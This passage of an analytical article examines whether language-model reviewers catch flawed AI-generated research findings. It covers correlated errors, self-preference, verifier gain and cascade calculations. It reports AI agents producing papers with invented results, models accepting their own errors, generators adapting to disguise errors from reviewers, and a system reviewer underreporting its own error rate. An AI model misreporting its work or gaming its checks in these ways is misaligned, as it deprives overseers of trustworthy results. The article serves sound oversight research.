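They also simulated a job market in which every firm has the same job description and interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms that choose independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so rejecting them everywhere wasn't necessarily a mistake. Still, if journals used similar models as filters, a good paper rejected by one journal would be less likely to be read at another.

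### What a panel of models is worth

Kohli (2026) turned error correlation into a number of votes. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

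effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. For two equally accurate models, this correlation is the same number as error consistency. Kohli measured an *r* of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

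The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, hardly better than the best single judge (71.8%). In a simulation, independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong on 9% of the pairs.

People disagreed about many of these sentences, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes only a minority opinion. That doesn't fully explain the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten human answers to the same kinds of item are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly reduced the panel's value, to 1.94 votes.

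Two other studies make it possible to compare related and unrelated models. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations of language models to check labels for products in online shops.

| Study | Judges | Correlation within families | Correlation between families | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
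| Bugaud | 17 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 2.9 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.6 |

Bugaud calculated the effective votes by a different method, so the last column is only roughly comparable. In all three studies, related models share more errors than unrelated ones, but the errors of unrelated models are also substantially correlated. At the lowest correlation in the table, even an unlimited number of judges from different families would provide only about three effective votes.

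A large family of models can also outvote a better model. Five of Bugaud's 17 models came from one family, Qwen2.5-VL. The best model was right and the combined vote was wrong on 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, depending on the test. Giving each family one vote corrected some of these errors, but lowered overall accuracy on one test because it gave weak families too much influence.

Choosing one model per developer doesn't guarantee that the models will make different errors. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's value fell to 1.93 votes. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). Skepthical, the review system described earlier, uses newer models from the same two developers to check each other's reading of equations. The correlation there could be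 much lower, because copying equations is a very different task from judging sentences, but it would need to be measured.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open models together provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would, and that model family, prompt style and training seed did not fully explain their shared errors.

### When a model judges a similar model's answer

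The models in these tests answered separately. A reviewer instead sees the generator's finished answer and decides whether to accept it, so similarity between the two models can cause harm in another way.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how similar each judge was to each model it judged. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

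Judges may give higher scores to models similar to themselves partly because those models are more accurate. Goel and colleagues therefore controlled for accuracy, and the correlation between similarity and score remained positive for every judge, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. Judges favored any model that made mistakes similar to their own, including models from other families.

Kim, Garg and colleagues show how a judge can overrate related models without preferring a style or a name. In their test, a judge marked an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. Wrong answers got credit whenever the judge had made the same mistake, so judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They also underrated stronger models, because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong. Specialists likewise rejected correct answers from GPT-6 Astra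 when their own solutions to physics problems contained errors. A reviewer weaker than the model producing the findings could reject valuable ones in this way.

### Checking oneself, a relative or a stranger

For a filter, what matters is how much better the accepted work is than the work that came in. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the difference "verifier gain":

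verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Solver accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and a checker accepts 54 of the right ones. If the checker also accepts 12 of the wrong ones, precision is 54 ÷ 66, or 82%, which is 22 points above solver accuracy. If it accepts 28 of the wrong ones, precision is 54 ÷ 82, or 66%, which is only 6 points above.

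The study covers 37 open models and nine kinds of task, from sudoku and school mathematics to graduate-level science questions. The models checked their own answers, answers from other models in their family and answers from other families. Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from other families. A model was more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled what the model would have written itself.

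More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Training in reasoning similarly made two generations of Qwen models better at checking other models but less useful for checking themselves.

One reason may be that reasoning models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check by the same model then adds little, because it has already missed the remaining errors.

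Verifier gain also predicts how much accuracy improves when a generator can keep trying. Lu and colleagues let models submit up to ten answers to each question, stopping when the checker accepted one, and accuracy improved by about as much as verifier gain had predicted. An AI system that can easily resubmit papers could exploit a filter in the same way. However many attempts it makes, the share of accepted papers that are sound will be no higher than the filter's precision.

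Checkers did better on mathematics and logic than on questions that require factual knowledge. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished one, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. Peer review involves checking both reasoning and facts. Using models from different developers may help less with claims about a small field in which all the models lack knowledge.

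### Accepting one's own errors

Lu and colleagues compared averages for different pairs of models, but some models are easier to fool than others. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated this difference from a model's tendency to accept its own errors. Six small open models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged wrong answers by all six, in a fresh session and without being told which model had written them.

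All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds that a model accepted an error were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. A checker that accepts half of the errors made by others would then accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

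Hiding the proposed answer didn't solve the problem. When a model answered the question again from scratch, it repeated an error in 79% of cases where the first answer was wrong. In another test, models revised their answers over five rounds of their own feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the checker had approved them. At most 6% had become right.

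A narrower check worked somewhat better. The model first identified a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the checker had accepted, but it also rejected 12% of the right ones. Jin and colleagues tested only small models, and reading a medical image is very different from reviewing a paper, so the size of the effect may differ for paper review.

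Studies of which text a model *prefers* have less consistent results. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share a preference for model-written text in general, but found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. It reviews an earlier test of 20 judges on answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Another study attributes most of the self-preference of strong judges to their answers being right. Choosing a reviewer from a different developer would do little to correct a preference that all models share.

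### Why pooled reviewers can still find more

The results on planted errors, however, seem to show that systems often miss different errors. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93, so the others caught 22 that the best one missed.

Part of the explanation is that Litvak pooled the systems' findings and counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it, while a majority vote ignores a judge who is right alone. In Kohli's data, at least one of the nine judges was right on 949 of the 1,000 pairs, although the average judge was right on only 68%. The 949 overstates the panel's ability, because with only three possible answers, a judge who dissents will sometimes be right by luck. Bugaud found a similar gap in one of the image tests. The vote scored 86.7%, but picking the best answer to each question from any of the 17 models would have scored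 95.1%.

The same models can therefore add almost nothing to one another in a vote and still catch more errors when their findings are pooled. But someone has to know which model to believe. In Litvak's test, the list of planted errors showed which model was right. An editor has no such list and can't act on every objection.

When different models review a real paper, they repeat each other more than people do. Kim and colleagues compared reviews of *Nature*-family papers and found that 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two models matched, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that models gave similar answers when asked for the limitations of a cancer research paper, while experts' answers differed from one another.

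*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested pooling reviews of work that a model had written. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model, in fresh sessions, together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

This is weaker evidence for using a second developer than it looks, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A more direct measure is the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number that at least one found. It was 52% for two reviews by the same model and between 37% and 46% for reviews by different models, so changing the model added some variety, but not much. Song excluded one set of reviews because he could not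 confirm that the text was the model's own output.

### Three kinds of error

How strongly two models' errors correlate depends on the cases as well as the models. Test questions, planted errors and a generator's own mistakes are different kinds of cases, and the correlation for the same two models could be high on one kind and low on another.

**Test questions** probably make models look more alike than they are. Some questions are ambiguous, and every model will tend to fail on those. In *LR-Robot* (2026), five models sorted 417 finance papers into categories and misclassified the same ones, which the study attributes to unclear abstracts. Models may also appear to share errors because the answer key is wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models each repeated 80 or 81 of the 84 errors that another judge had made with high confidence. One explanation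 the study considers is that all the judges followed the written criteria and the people who supplied the labels did not.

Planted errors may make models look more independent than they are. These errors are inserted into a finished paper, so they don't come from the reasoning a model would have used to write it. A reviewer that would never have made the mistake is well placed to notice it. Whether it does may depend largely on which passages it checks, which can vary from model to model. Planted errors can also look out of place. Human readers found that 34% of the contradictions a model inserted for *Beyond Imitation* did not fit well with the sentences around them. Every review system in that study did worse on real mistakes than on the inserted ones.

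**A generator's own mistakes** are the ones that matter for filtering AI-written papers. Unlike the other two kinds, they have already got past the generator's checks. Suppose a generator makes 100 errors and catches 60 of them before submission. A reviewer that also catches 60% of errors, independently of the generator, would find 24 of the remaining 40. With an error consistency of 0.4, close to the correlation between families in Kohli's study, it would find only about 14. Its detection rate would fall from 60% to 36% without either model getting worse, and a test with planted errors would still show 60%.

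All this assumes that correlations measured on test questions also hold for errors in research. The correlations may be lower in research, because a paper can go wrong in many more ways than a question with four options, or higher, because generators and reviewers learn what a good paper looks like from the same published literature.

### Errors that AI systems made in their own work

The best way to settle whether related models miss the same errors would be to collect errors that AI systems made in their own research and record which reviewers missed each one. Several studies do part of this.

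For *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), models judged proofs of advanced mathematics that other models had written:

| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 79% | 73% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% |

A generator really made these errors, and two of the three checkers accepted more than half of them. But the rates don't show whether the checkers accepted the same invalid proofs.

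*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes at least one invalid proof that three simpler checking procedures all accepted repeatedly. An agent that had to verify every step separately found the fatal flaw in this proof and in the other nine invalid ones, and it accepted eight of the 11 valid proofs. Changing the checking method may therefore remove some shared blind spots that changing the model would not.

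*QED* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs for open problems. At first, the same model wrote and checked each proof in separate sessions. The paper reports that the checker often missed subtle flaws, which led to a more independent check. It gives no rates, so the evidence is anecdotal.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten recent models reviewed wrong and correct versions of code that models had written. The four Claude models and three models from Chinese developers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. No model's acceptance rate for correct code was more than 15 percentage points above its rate for wrong code. Models from the same developer seem similarly strict in this test, so an editor who replaced one with another would probably get the same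 kind of mistake.

Studies of whole papers come closest to testing whether related models miss the same errors. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code (running on Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (Kimi K2.5) each wrote 39 computer science papers. Each agent then reviewed all 117 papers with access to the code and logs, and the researchers inspected the papers for invented results. Scores are on a 0-to-10 scale.

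| | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Score from Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Score from Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Papers that did not match their code or results, according to people | 31% | 5% | 77% |

Codex was the only reviewer that preferred Codex's papers. This could be self-preference, but Codex may also have been right, because those papers had by far the fewest mismatches with their own files. Most of the variation in scores comes from how severe each reviewer was. Kimi Code gave its own papers an average score of 5.0, although more than three quarters of them did not match their files. It was generous to the other agents' papers too.

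The scores can't show whether Claude Code overlooked more invented results in its own papers than Codex did. Zhang and colleagues have released the reviews and their inspection results, so someone could count these misses. However, the inspectors had read the agents' reviews before judging the papers and may have missed errors that none of the agents mentioned, which are the ones a study of shared blind spots most needs to include.

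In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) submitted 37 papers by six AI research systems to three automated reviewers, which accepted ten. Each accepted paper then got three human reviews, 59% of which reported invented or unsupported claims. The human reviewers knew the papers were AI-written, which may have made them more suspicious. Even so, a panel of three model reviewers approved several papers with problems that people noticed. The study doesn't record which reviewer missed which claim, or how closely the reviewers were related to the systems that wrote the papers.

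Reviewers from every developer will miss an error if the paper contains no evidence of it, however different their models are. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues on hidden flaws in the methods of AI research systems, some natural and some induced. Half of the cases were flawed. The audit was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the manuscript, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time when it had the code, logs and other files.

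No published study appears to compare how often reviewers from the generator's model family and reviewers from other families miss the errors that AI systems made in their own research. Such a study would need human experts to list the errors in a sample of AI-written papers before seeing any model's review, and then a record of which reviewers found each error. Until one exists, any estimate of how much a second developer's model would help a filter has to rely on error correlations measured on test questions or planted errors.

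## Calculating what never reaches a human reader

A few rates are enough to work out how many flawed findings get past a filter and how many good ones it hides. Suppose AI systems produce 10,000 findings, of which 2,000 are flawed. A model reviewer flags 70% of the flawed findings and 10% of the sound ones, as in the 100-paper example in the first section:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
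| 2,000 flawed findings | 1,400 | 600 |
| 8,000 sound findings | 800 | 7,200 |

### Who reads what

If people read only the flagged findings, they read 2,200 and clear the 800 sound ones. The other 7,800 go forward unread, and 600 of them are flawed. That is 7.7%, down from 20% before filtering. That rate may be low enough for routine results, but not for ones that other research will build on.

If people read only what passes, they read 7,800 findings and miss the 800 sound ones that the reviewer flagged. Suppose 80 of the 8,000 sound findings are important. If the reviewer flags these at the same rate as other sound findings, people miss eight of them. The loss grows if the reviewer objects more often to unfamiliar work. At a false-positive rate of 25% for important findings, people would miss 20. This rule doesn't save much work either, since people still read 78% of the findings.

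Now suppose people have time to read only 1,000 findings. A reviewer that only flags findings can't rank the unflagged ones, so people pick 1,000 of those at random and get about 923 sound findings and 77 flawed ones. About 7,077 sound findings go unread, 800 because the reviewer wrongly flagged them and the rest because people ran out of time. People would see about nine of the 80 important findings, and halving the false-positive rate would hardly change that. To raise that number much, the reviewer would have to recognize which findings are important.

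### Why errors survive several reviewers

One way to reduce the 600 missed errors is to add reviewers and let a finding pass only if all of them accept it. Suppose each flawed finding contains one error, and each reviewer misses 30% of the errors, independently of the others. Then 2,000 × 0.3² = 180 errors get past two reviewers, and 2,000 × 0.3⁵, or about 5 errors, get past five reviewers.

Some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose reviewers miss 1,000 easy errors 10% of the time and 1,000 hard errors 50% of the time. One reviewer misses 600 (100 + 500), the same number as if every error had a 30% chance of being missed. Two reviewers miss 1,000 × 0.1² + 1,000 × 0.5² = 260, instead of 2,000 × 0.3² = 180, because most of the errors that reach the second reviewer are hard ones.

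Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives the general formula. Each error has an acceptance rate α, the probability that a reviewer accepts the finding that contains it. The error survives *k* reviewers with probability α*ᵏ*, so

share of errors that survive *k* reviewers = average of α*ᵏ* over all errors

This average is called the *k*-th moment of α. For two reviewers, it equals the square of the mean plus the variance. The variance is the correlation between the two reviewers' verdicts on an error, multiplied by mean × (1 − mean). If the mean and the correlation are both 0.3, the variance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. The share of errors that survives is then 0.3² + 0.063 = 0.153, or 15.3%, which is 306 errors.

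With more than two reviewers, the result also depends on how the acceptance rates are spread between 0 and 1. Han uses the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on that range. The first reviewer then misses 30% of the errors, the second misses 51% of those that reach it, and the fifth misses 74% of those that reach it. About 98 errors get past all five, twenty times as many as with independent reviewers.

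### Errors that no reviewer catches

In that calculation, the number of flawed findings that get through still shrinks towards zero as reviewers are added. But if a tenth of the 2,000 flawed findings contain errors that no reviewer ever catches, at least 200 will get through however many reviewers there are. Even if the filter never flagged a sound finding, at least 2.4% of what it passed would be flawed.

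| Reviewers | Errors left if reviewers are independent | With a correlation of 0.3 | If no reviewer ever catches a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 180 | 306 | 289 |
| 3 | 54 | 191 | 220 |
| 5 | 5 | 98 | 201 |
| 10 | fewer than 1 | 36 | 200 |

The last column assumes that each reviewer independently has a 22% chance of missing each of the other 1,800 errors, so a single reviewer still misses 600 in total. The last two columns are similar for up to two reviewers, but with ten, one has more than five times as many errors as the other.

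The correlation between pairs of reviewers isn't enough to tell which column is closer to the truth. If the correlation is 0.3, two reviewers will both miss 306 errors, but the number that five reviewers all miss could be anywhere from about 41 to 229. It would be 229 if there are 228 errors that no reviewer ever catches and each reviewer misses any other error 21% of the time.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves a general version of this point and tests it on 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 gave a wrong answer to 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Calculations from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. Every model failed on the same 7.9% of programming tasks, which Chen graded by running the code. The models were answering questions, not reviewing papers, and 17 problems is a small number. Still, the result suggests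 that calculations from pairwise correlations, including the one that gave 98 errors, may be too optimistic.

Reviewing the same errors repeatedly would be more informative, but it takes many reviews to identify errors that a reviewer always misses. Han simulated two sets of errors. In one, the reviewer always missed a tenth of the errors, and in the other it missed that tenth 97% of the time. The two sets looked nearly the same with five reviews per error and became distinguishable only with 50. The difference hardly matters for a filter with a handful of reviewers, since 172 of 200 errors with a 97% acceptance rate would still get past all five reviewers.

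### What extra reviewers do to sound findings

Each added reviewer also raises false alarms. If five reviewers each independently flag 10% of the 8,000 sound findings, together they flag 8,000 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 3,276. Correlation lowers this total, because reviewers that make the same false objections flag the same findings. With a correlation of 0.3 between their false alarms, the total is about 2,165.

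Each added reviewer stops more sound findings per flawed one than the reviewer before it. At that correlation, the second reviewer stops another 294 flawed findings and 504 sound ones, or 1.7 sound findings for every flawed one. The fifth stops another 34 flawed findings and 223 sound ones, or more than six for every flawed one.

Going from one reviewer to five hides another 1,365 sound findings if people read only what passes. If they read only what the reviewers flag, no sound findings are lost, but the extra reviewers raise the number of findings people have to open from 2,200 to 4,067.

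At least the flawed share of the unflagged pile keeps falling in this example, from 7.7% to 1.7%. Han shows that this isn't guaranteed. In one calculation, half of all answers are correct, and a reviewer accepts 67% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones on average. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 69% with one reviewer to 79% with five, then falls to 62% with twenty. Few correct answers in this case are almost certain to pass, but some wrong answers are, so a long series of reviewers eliminates correct answers faster than the most deceptive wrong ones.

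In many AI systems, a false alarm wastes only computing time, because the model can answer the same question again. But if the reviewer wrongly rejects a discovery that the generator is unlikely to make again, another attempt probably won't recover it.

### Second chances at other venues

Authors can send a rejected paper to another journal, so one false alarm needn't be final. The hiring simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, described earlier, gives some idea of how much trying again helps when every decision-maker uses a language model. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview from any of them, compared with 0.3% if the firms chose applicants at random. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get no interview, because all the firms would interview the same quarter of the applicants.

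Han's formula also applies to repeated rejections. With an average rejection rate of 75% and a correlation of 0.3, the beta distribution predicts that 22% of applicants are rejected by all 20 firms, close to the simulated result.

Suppose each of the 10,000 findings can go to up to five venues, each with a filter like the one in the worked example. If the filters' false alarms were independent, all five would reject, on average, less than one of the 8,000 sound findings. With a correlation of 0.3 between false alarms, all five would reject about 62. If every venue used the same filter and it always gave the same verdict on the same finding, all 800 sound findings it wrongly rejected would stay unread.

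Using several filters also gives flawed findings more chances to pass. A single filter passes 600 of the 2,000 flawed findings, but about 1,283 would pass at least one of five filters with a correlation of 0.3, and 1,664 would pass at least one of five independent filters. Diverse filters therefore let through more good work and more bad work. Which effect matters more depends on whether people read what passes.

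The 20% in the hiring result doesn't show how many of the excluded applicants deserved an interview. Kim, Garg and colleagues rated by hand how well some of the applicants suited the jobs, but the 20% doesn't take those ratings into account. The 0.3% baseline is also a limited comparison, because it describes firms that ignore merit entirely, and even excellent judges working independently would all reject some of the same people.

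The results also change when firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill. In a second simulation, which used the hand-rated applicants, each of 15 firms could hire one of 30 people. Firms made their best hires with the latest model from each developer, although those models' ratings were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. Among the model-based methods, firms did worst when they all used the same model. A conference with a fixed number of talks is in a similar position, because it will fill its programme whatever filter it uses. The harm from a false alarm there is the difference in quality between the paper that got the slot and the one that should have.

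Exclusion could be less serious for findings than for job applicants, because a paper can be posted online without passing any filter and may need only one reader who sees its value. It could also be more serious, because job applicants have a strong reason to keep trying, while a finding from an automated system may have no author who cares enough to resubmit it.

### Generators that change in response

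The calculations so far assume the reviewer's detection rate stays at 70%, but a better generator can lower it. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged solutions to school mathematics problems without an answer key. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 55% of those from a model 28 times larger, although the rates were similar for the three largest models tested.

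If the reviewer in the worked example missed 55% of errors instead of 30%, 1,100 flawed findings would get through, up from 600. A better generator should also make fewer errors, but even if it made half as many, 550 would still get through.

Generators may also adapt to a reviewer on purpose. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* models this as a game between authors and reviewers. Authors choose between exploratory research and research designed to be accepted. Reviewers choose between checking claims carefully and relying on signs of quality that are easy to check, which the paper calls proxy review. Either group can include people and machines, and both gradually switch to whichever strategy works better for them.

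In the main example, getting a paper accepted is worth 1, and the effort of research subtracts 0.1 if it is acceptance-oriented and 0.2 if it is exploratory. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, and proxy reviewers reverse those rates. When all reviewers are careful, exploratory research yields 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 and acceptance-oriented research yields 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. Acceptance-oriented research yields more once over a quarter of reviews rely on proxies. Acceptance-oriented papers in turn add to reviewers' workload, and once more than half of authors write them, proxy review yields more for reviewers than careful review.

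This leads to one of two stable outcomes, depending on where the community starts. Either all research is exploratory and all review is careful, or all research is acceptance-oriented and all review relies on proxies. The acceptance rate is 65% in both, so counting publications wouldn't reveal which outcome a field had reached. But if an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an acceptance-oriented one 0.6, the value per submission is 0.65 in the first outcome and 0.39 in the second.

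The good outcome is harder to sustain when papers are easy to produce. If acceptance-oriented authors can submit two papers for every exploratory one, their strategy yields 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 even under careful review, and the good outcome is no longer stable. An institution relying on audits alone would have to pay for careful review of more than 75% of papers to guarantee an escape from the bad outcome. Auditing a smaller share could still protect a field where most review is already careful.

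These figures come from illustrative parameters, and the paper doesn't offer them as a forecast. If acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2 instead of 0.6, the proxy outcome would be better, at 0.78. The basic model has only two strategies on each side and no limit on the number of papers accepted. Without the effect of authors' choices on reviewers' incentives, both simulated communities tested in the paper end up with careful review.

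Some evidence suggests that proxies can be exploited. The paper cites an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which model reviewers accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82%. But the strength of the feedback in real peer review is unknown.

In the worked example, adaptation could look like progress. Suppose generators revise the 1,400 flagged papers until the reviewer accepts them, and that revision fixes half of the papers but only disguises the errors in the rest. The reviewer would then flag no flawed papers, but the number it accepts would rise from 600 to 1,300.

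Rajput and colleagues measured a similar gap in a system that trained a small model on a stronger model's corrections. The system's own reviewer estimated that about 3% of the system's delivered answers were wrong, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. The estimate didn't change when training made the small model worse. This was a single training run, so the exact figures could differ in another.

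### What lowers the correlation

Han's advice is to stop adding similar reviewers once their correlation is high, and to change the model family or the source of evidence instead. This table compares several filters for the same 10,000 findings:

| Filter | Flawed findings not flagged | Sound findings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 600 | 800 |
| Two from the same family | 365 | 1,203 |
| Two from different families | 344 | 1,239 |
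| Five with a correlation of 0.3 | 98 | 2,165 |
| One much stronger reviewer | about 100 | about 1,200 |

The two family rows use the correlations Kohli measured on sentence judgements (0.44 within families and 0.39 between them), with the assumption that false alarms are equally correlated. A second reviewer from another family catches only 21 more errors than one from the same family. With the correlations from the other two studies compared earlier, it would catch 59 or 80 more.

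Using another developer's model is still sensible, since it usually costs no more, but the developer is a poor guide to how different a model is. Lu and colleagues found that even among models from different families, checking helped less when their solutions were more alike. Combining the verdicts in more sophisticated ways doesn't help much either. The methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

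The last row uses rates from Rajput and colleagues' test on harder mathematics. GPT-4.1 accepted about 5% of the wrong solutions from a small Qwen model. It flagged 46% of all solutions although only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. At those rates, one reviewer would catch as many errors as five correlated ones and flag about 1,000 fewer sound findings. But GPT-4.1 was much stronger than the model it was checking and could solve most of the problems itself, an advantage that a filter for the best generators' findings won't have.

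Running the code gives a reviewer evidence that isn't in the paper, which can help even when the reviewer and the generator are the same model. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a generator may have had the same tools but not used them on the claim that turned out to be wrong. A reviewer can check that claim by repeating one calculation or looking up one source.

Suppose 120 of the 200 errors that no reader of the paper catches are reported results that the code doesn't produce. Running the code would lower the limit from 200 to 80, which adding readers could not do. The remaining 80 might be unfair comparisons or unsuitable datasets, which running the code wouldn't reveal because it would produce the same numbers as the paper.

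Formal proof checking depends even less on a language model's judgement. A mathematician or a model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules, however persuasive the argument is. *From Solvers to Research* reports that the LeanMarathon system formalized seven theorems from two papers in three autonomous runs, with no gaps in the proofs.

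However, a correct proof can answer the wrong question. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the full figures for the project on 700 Erdős problems described earlier. The AI system's checker passed 212 answers, and people could clearly mark 200 of them right or wrong. Of those 200, 137 were wrong and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 relied on flawed or misread problem statements, which often made the solution trivial.

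A proof checker would probably have stopped most of the 137. It could have accepted all the other 50 if someone had formalized the statements as the AI system understood them. It couldn't have shown which results were new, and the experts' hardest step was searching the literature for earlier solutions. Most science outside mathematics has no proofs to check.

People can also read a random sample of the findings that the filter keeps from them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* proposes such a sample for apparently uncontroversial papers. In the worked example, a sample of 300 of the 7,800 unflagged findings would contain about 23 flawed ones. From that, an editor could estimate that about 600 of the unflagged findings were flawed, with a range of about 360 to 840. If the readers noticed only 70% of the flaws, the best estimate would fall to 420.

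Sampling measures the problem much better than it fixes it. Those 300 readings would remove at most 23 of the 600 flawed findings. A sample of 300 from the 2,200 flagged findings would recover about 109 sound ones, but only about one of the eight important ones. Still, sampling can reveal errors that every model misses, if the readers can recognize them, and it doesn't require knowing the correlation between reviewers.

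### Rates that nobody has measured

The worked example assumes that 20% of findings are flawed, but the true share could be much higher for AI systems working on hard problems. If 9,000 of the 10,000 findings were flawed, the same filter would pass 2,700 flawed findings and 900 sound ones, so three quarters of the findings it passed would be flawed. In Feng and colleagues' project, which was closer to this case, 68.5% of the answers that people could grade were wrong even after filtering.

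The example also assumes that every flawed finding has only one error. A reviewer that catches 70% of errors would catch at least one error 97% of the time in a paper with three independent errors. Papers with a single subtle error would therefore make up a larger share of what gets through.

The correlation between reviewers is the least certain input. It has to be measured on the generator's own errors, and Han knows of no such measurement for a real generator and a series of reviewers. Han tested the theory only on simulated data. The theory also treats reviewers as interchangeable, whereas a panel from several model families would need a separate acceptance rate for each. A first estimate of the correlation would need only two verdicts on each of many known errors, but getting experts to identify the errors would be harder than collecting the verdicts.

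Researchers know least about the good findings that filters discard. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner et al., 2026) describes an AI system that made 3,800 attempts at open problems from mathematics and computer science papers. The system flagged 485 results as promising, and the researchers estimate that about 214 of these solved the problem. They did not systematically review the other 3,315 and acknowledge that the screening may have missed useful results. If 2% of those attempts succeeded, the screening missed about 66 solutions.
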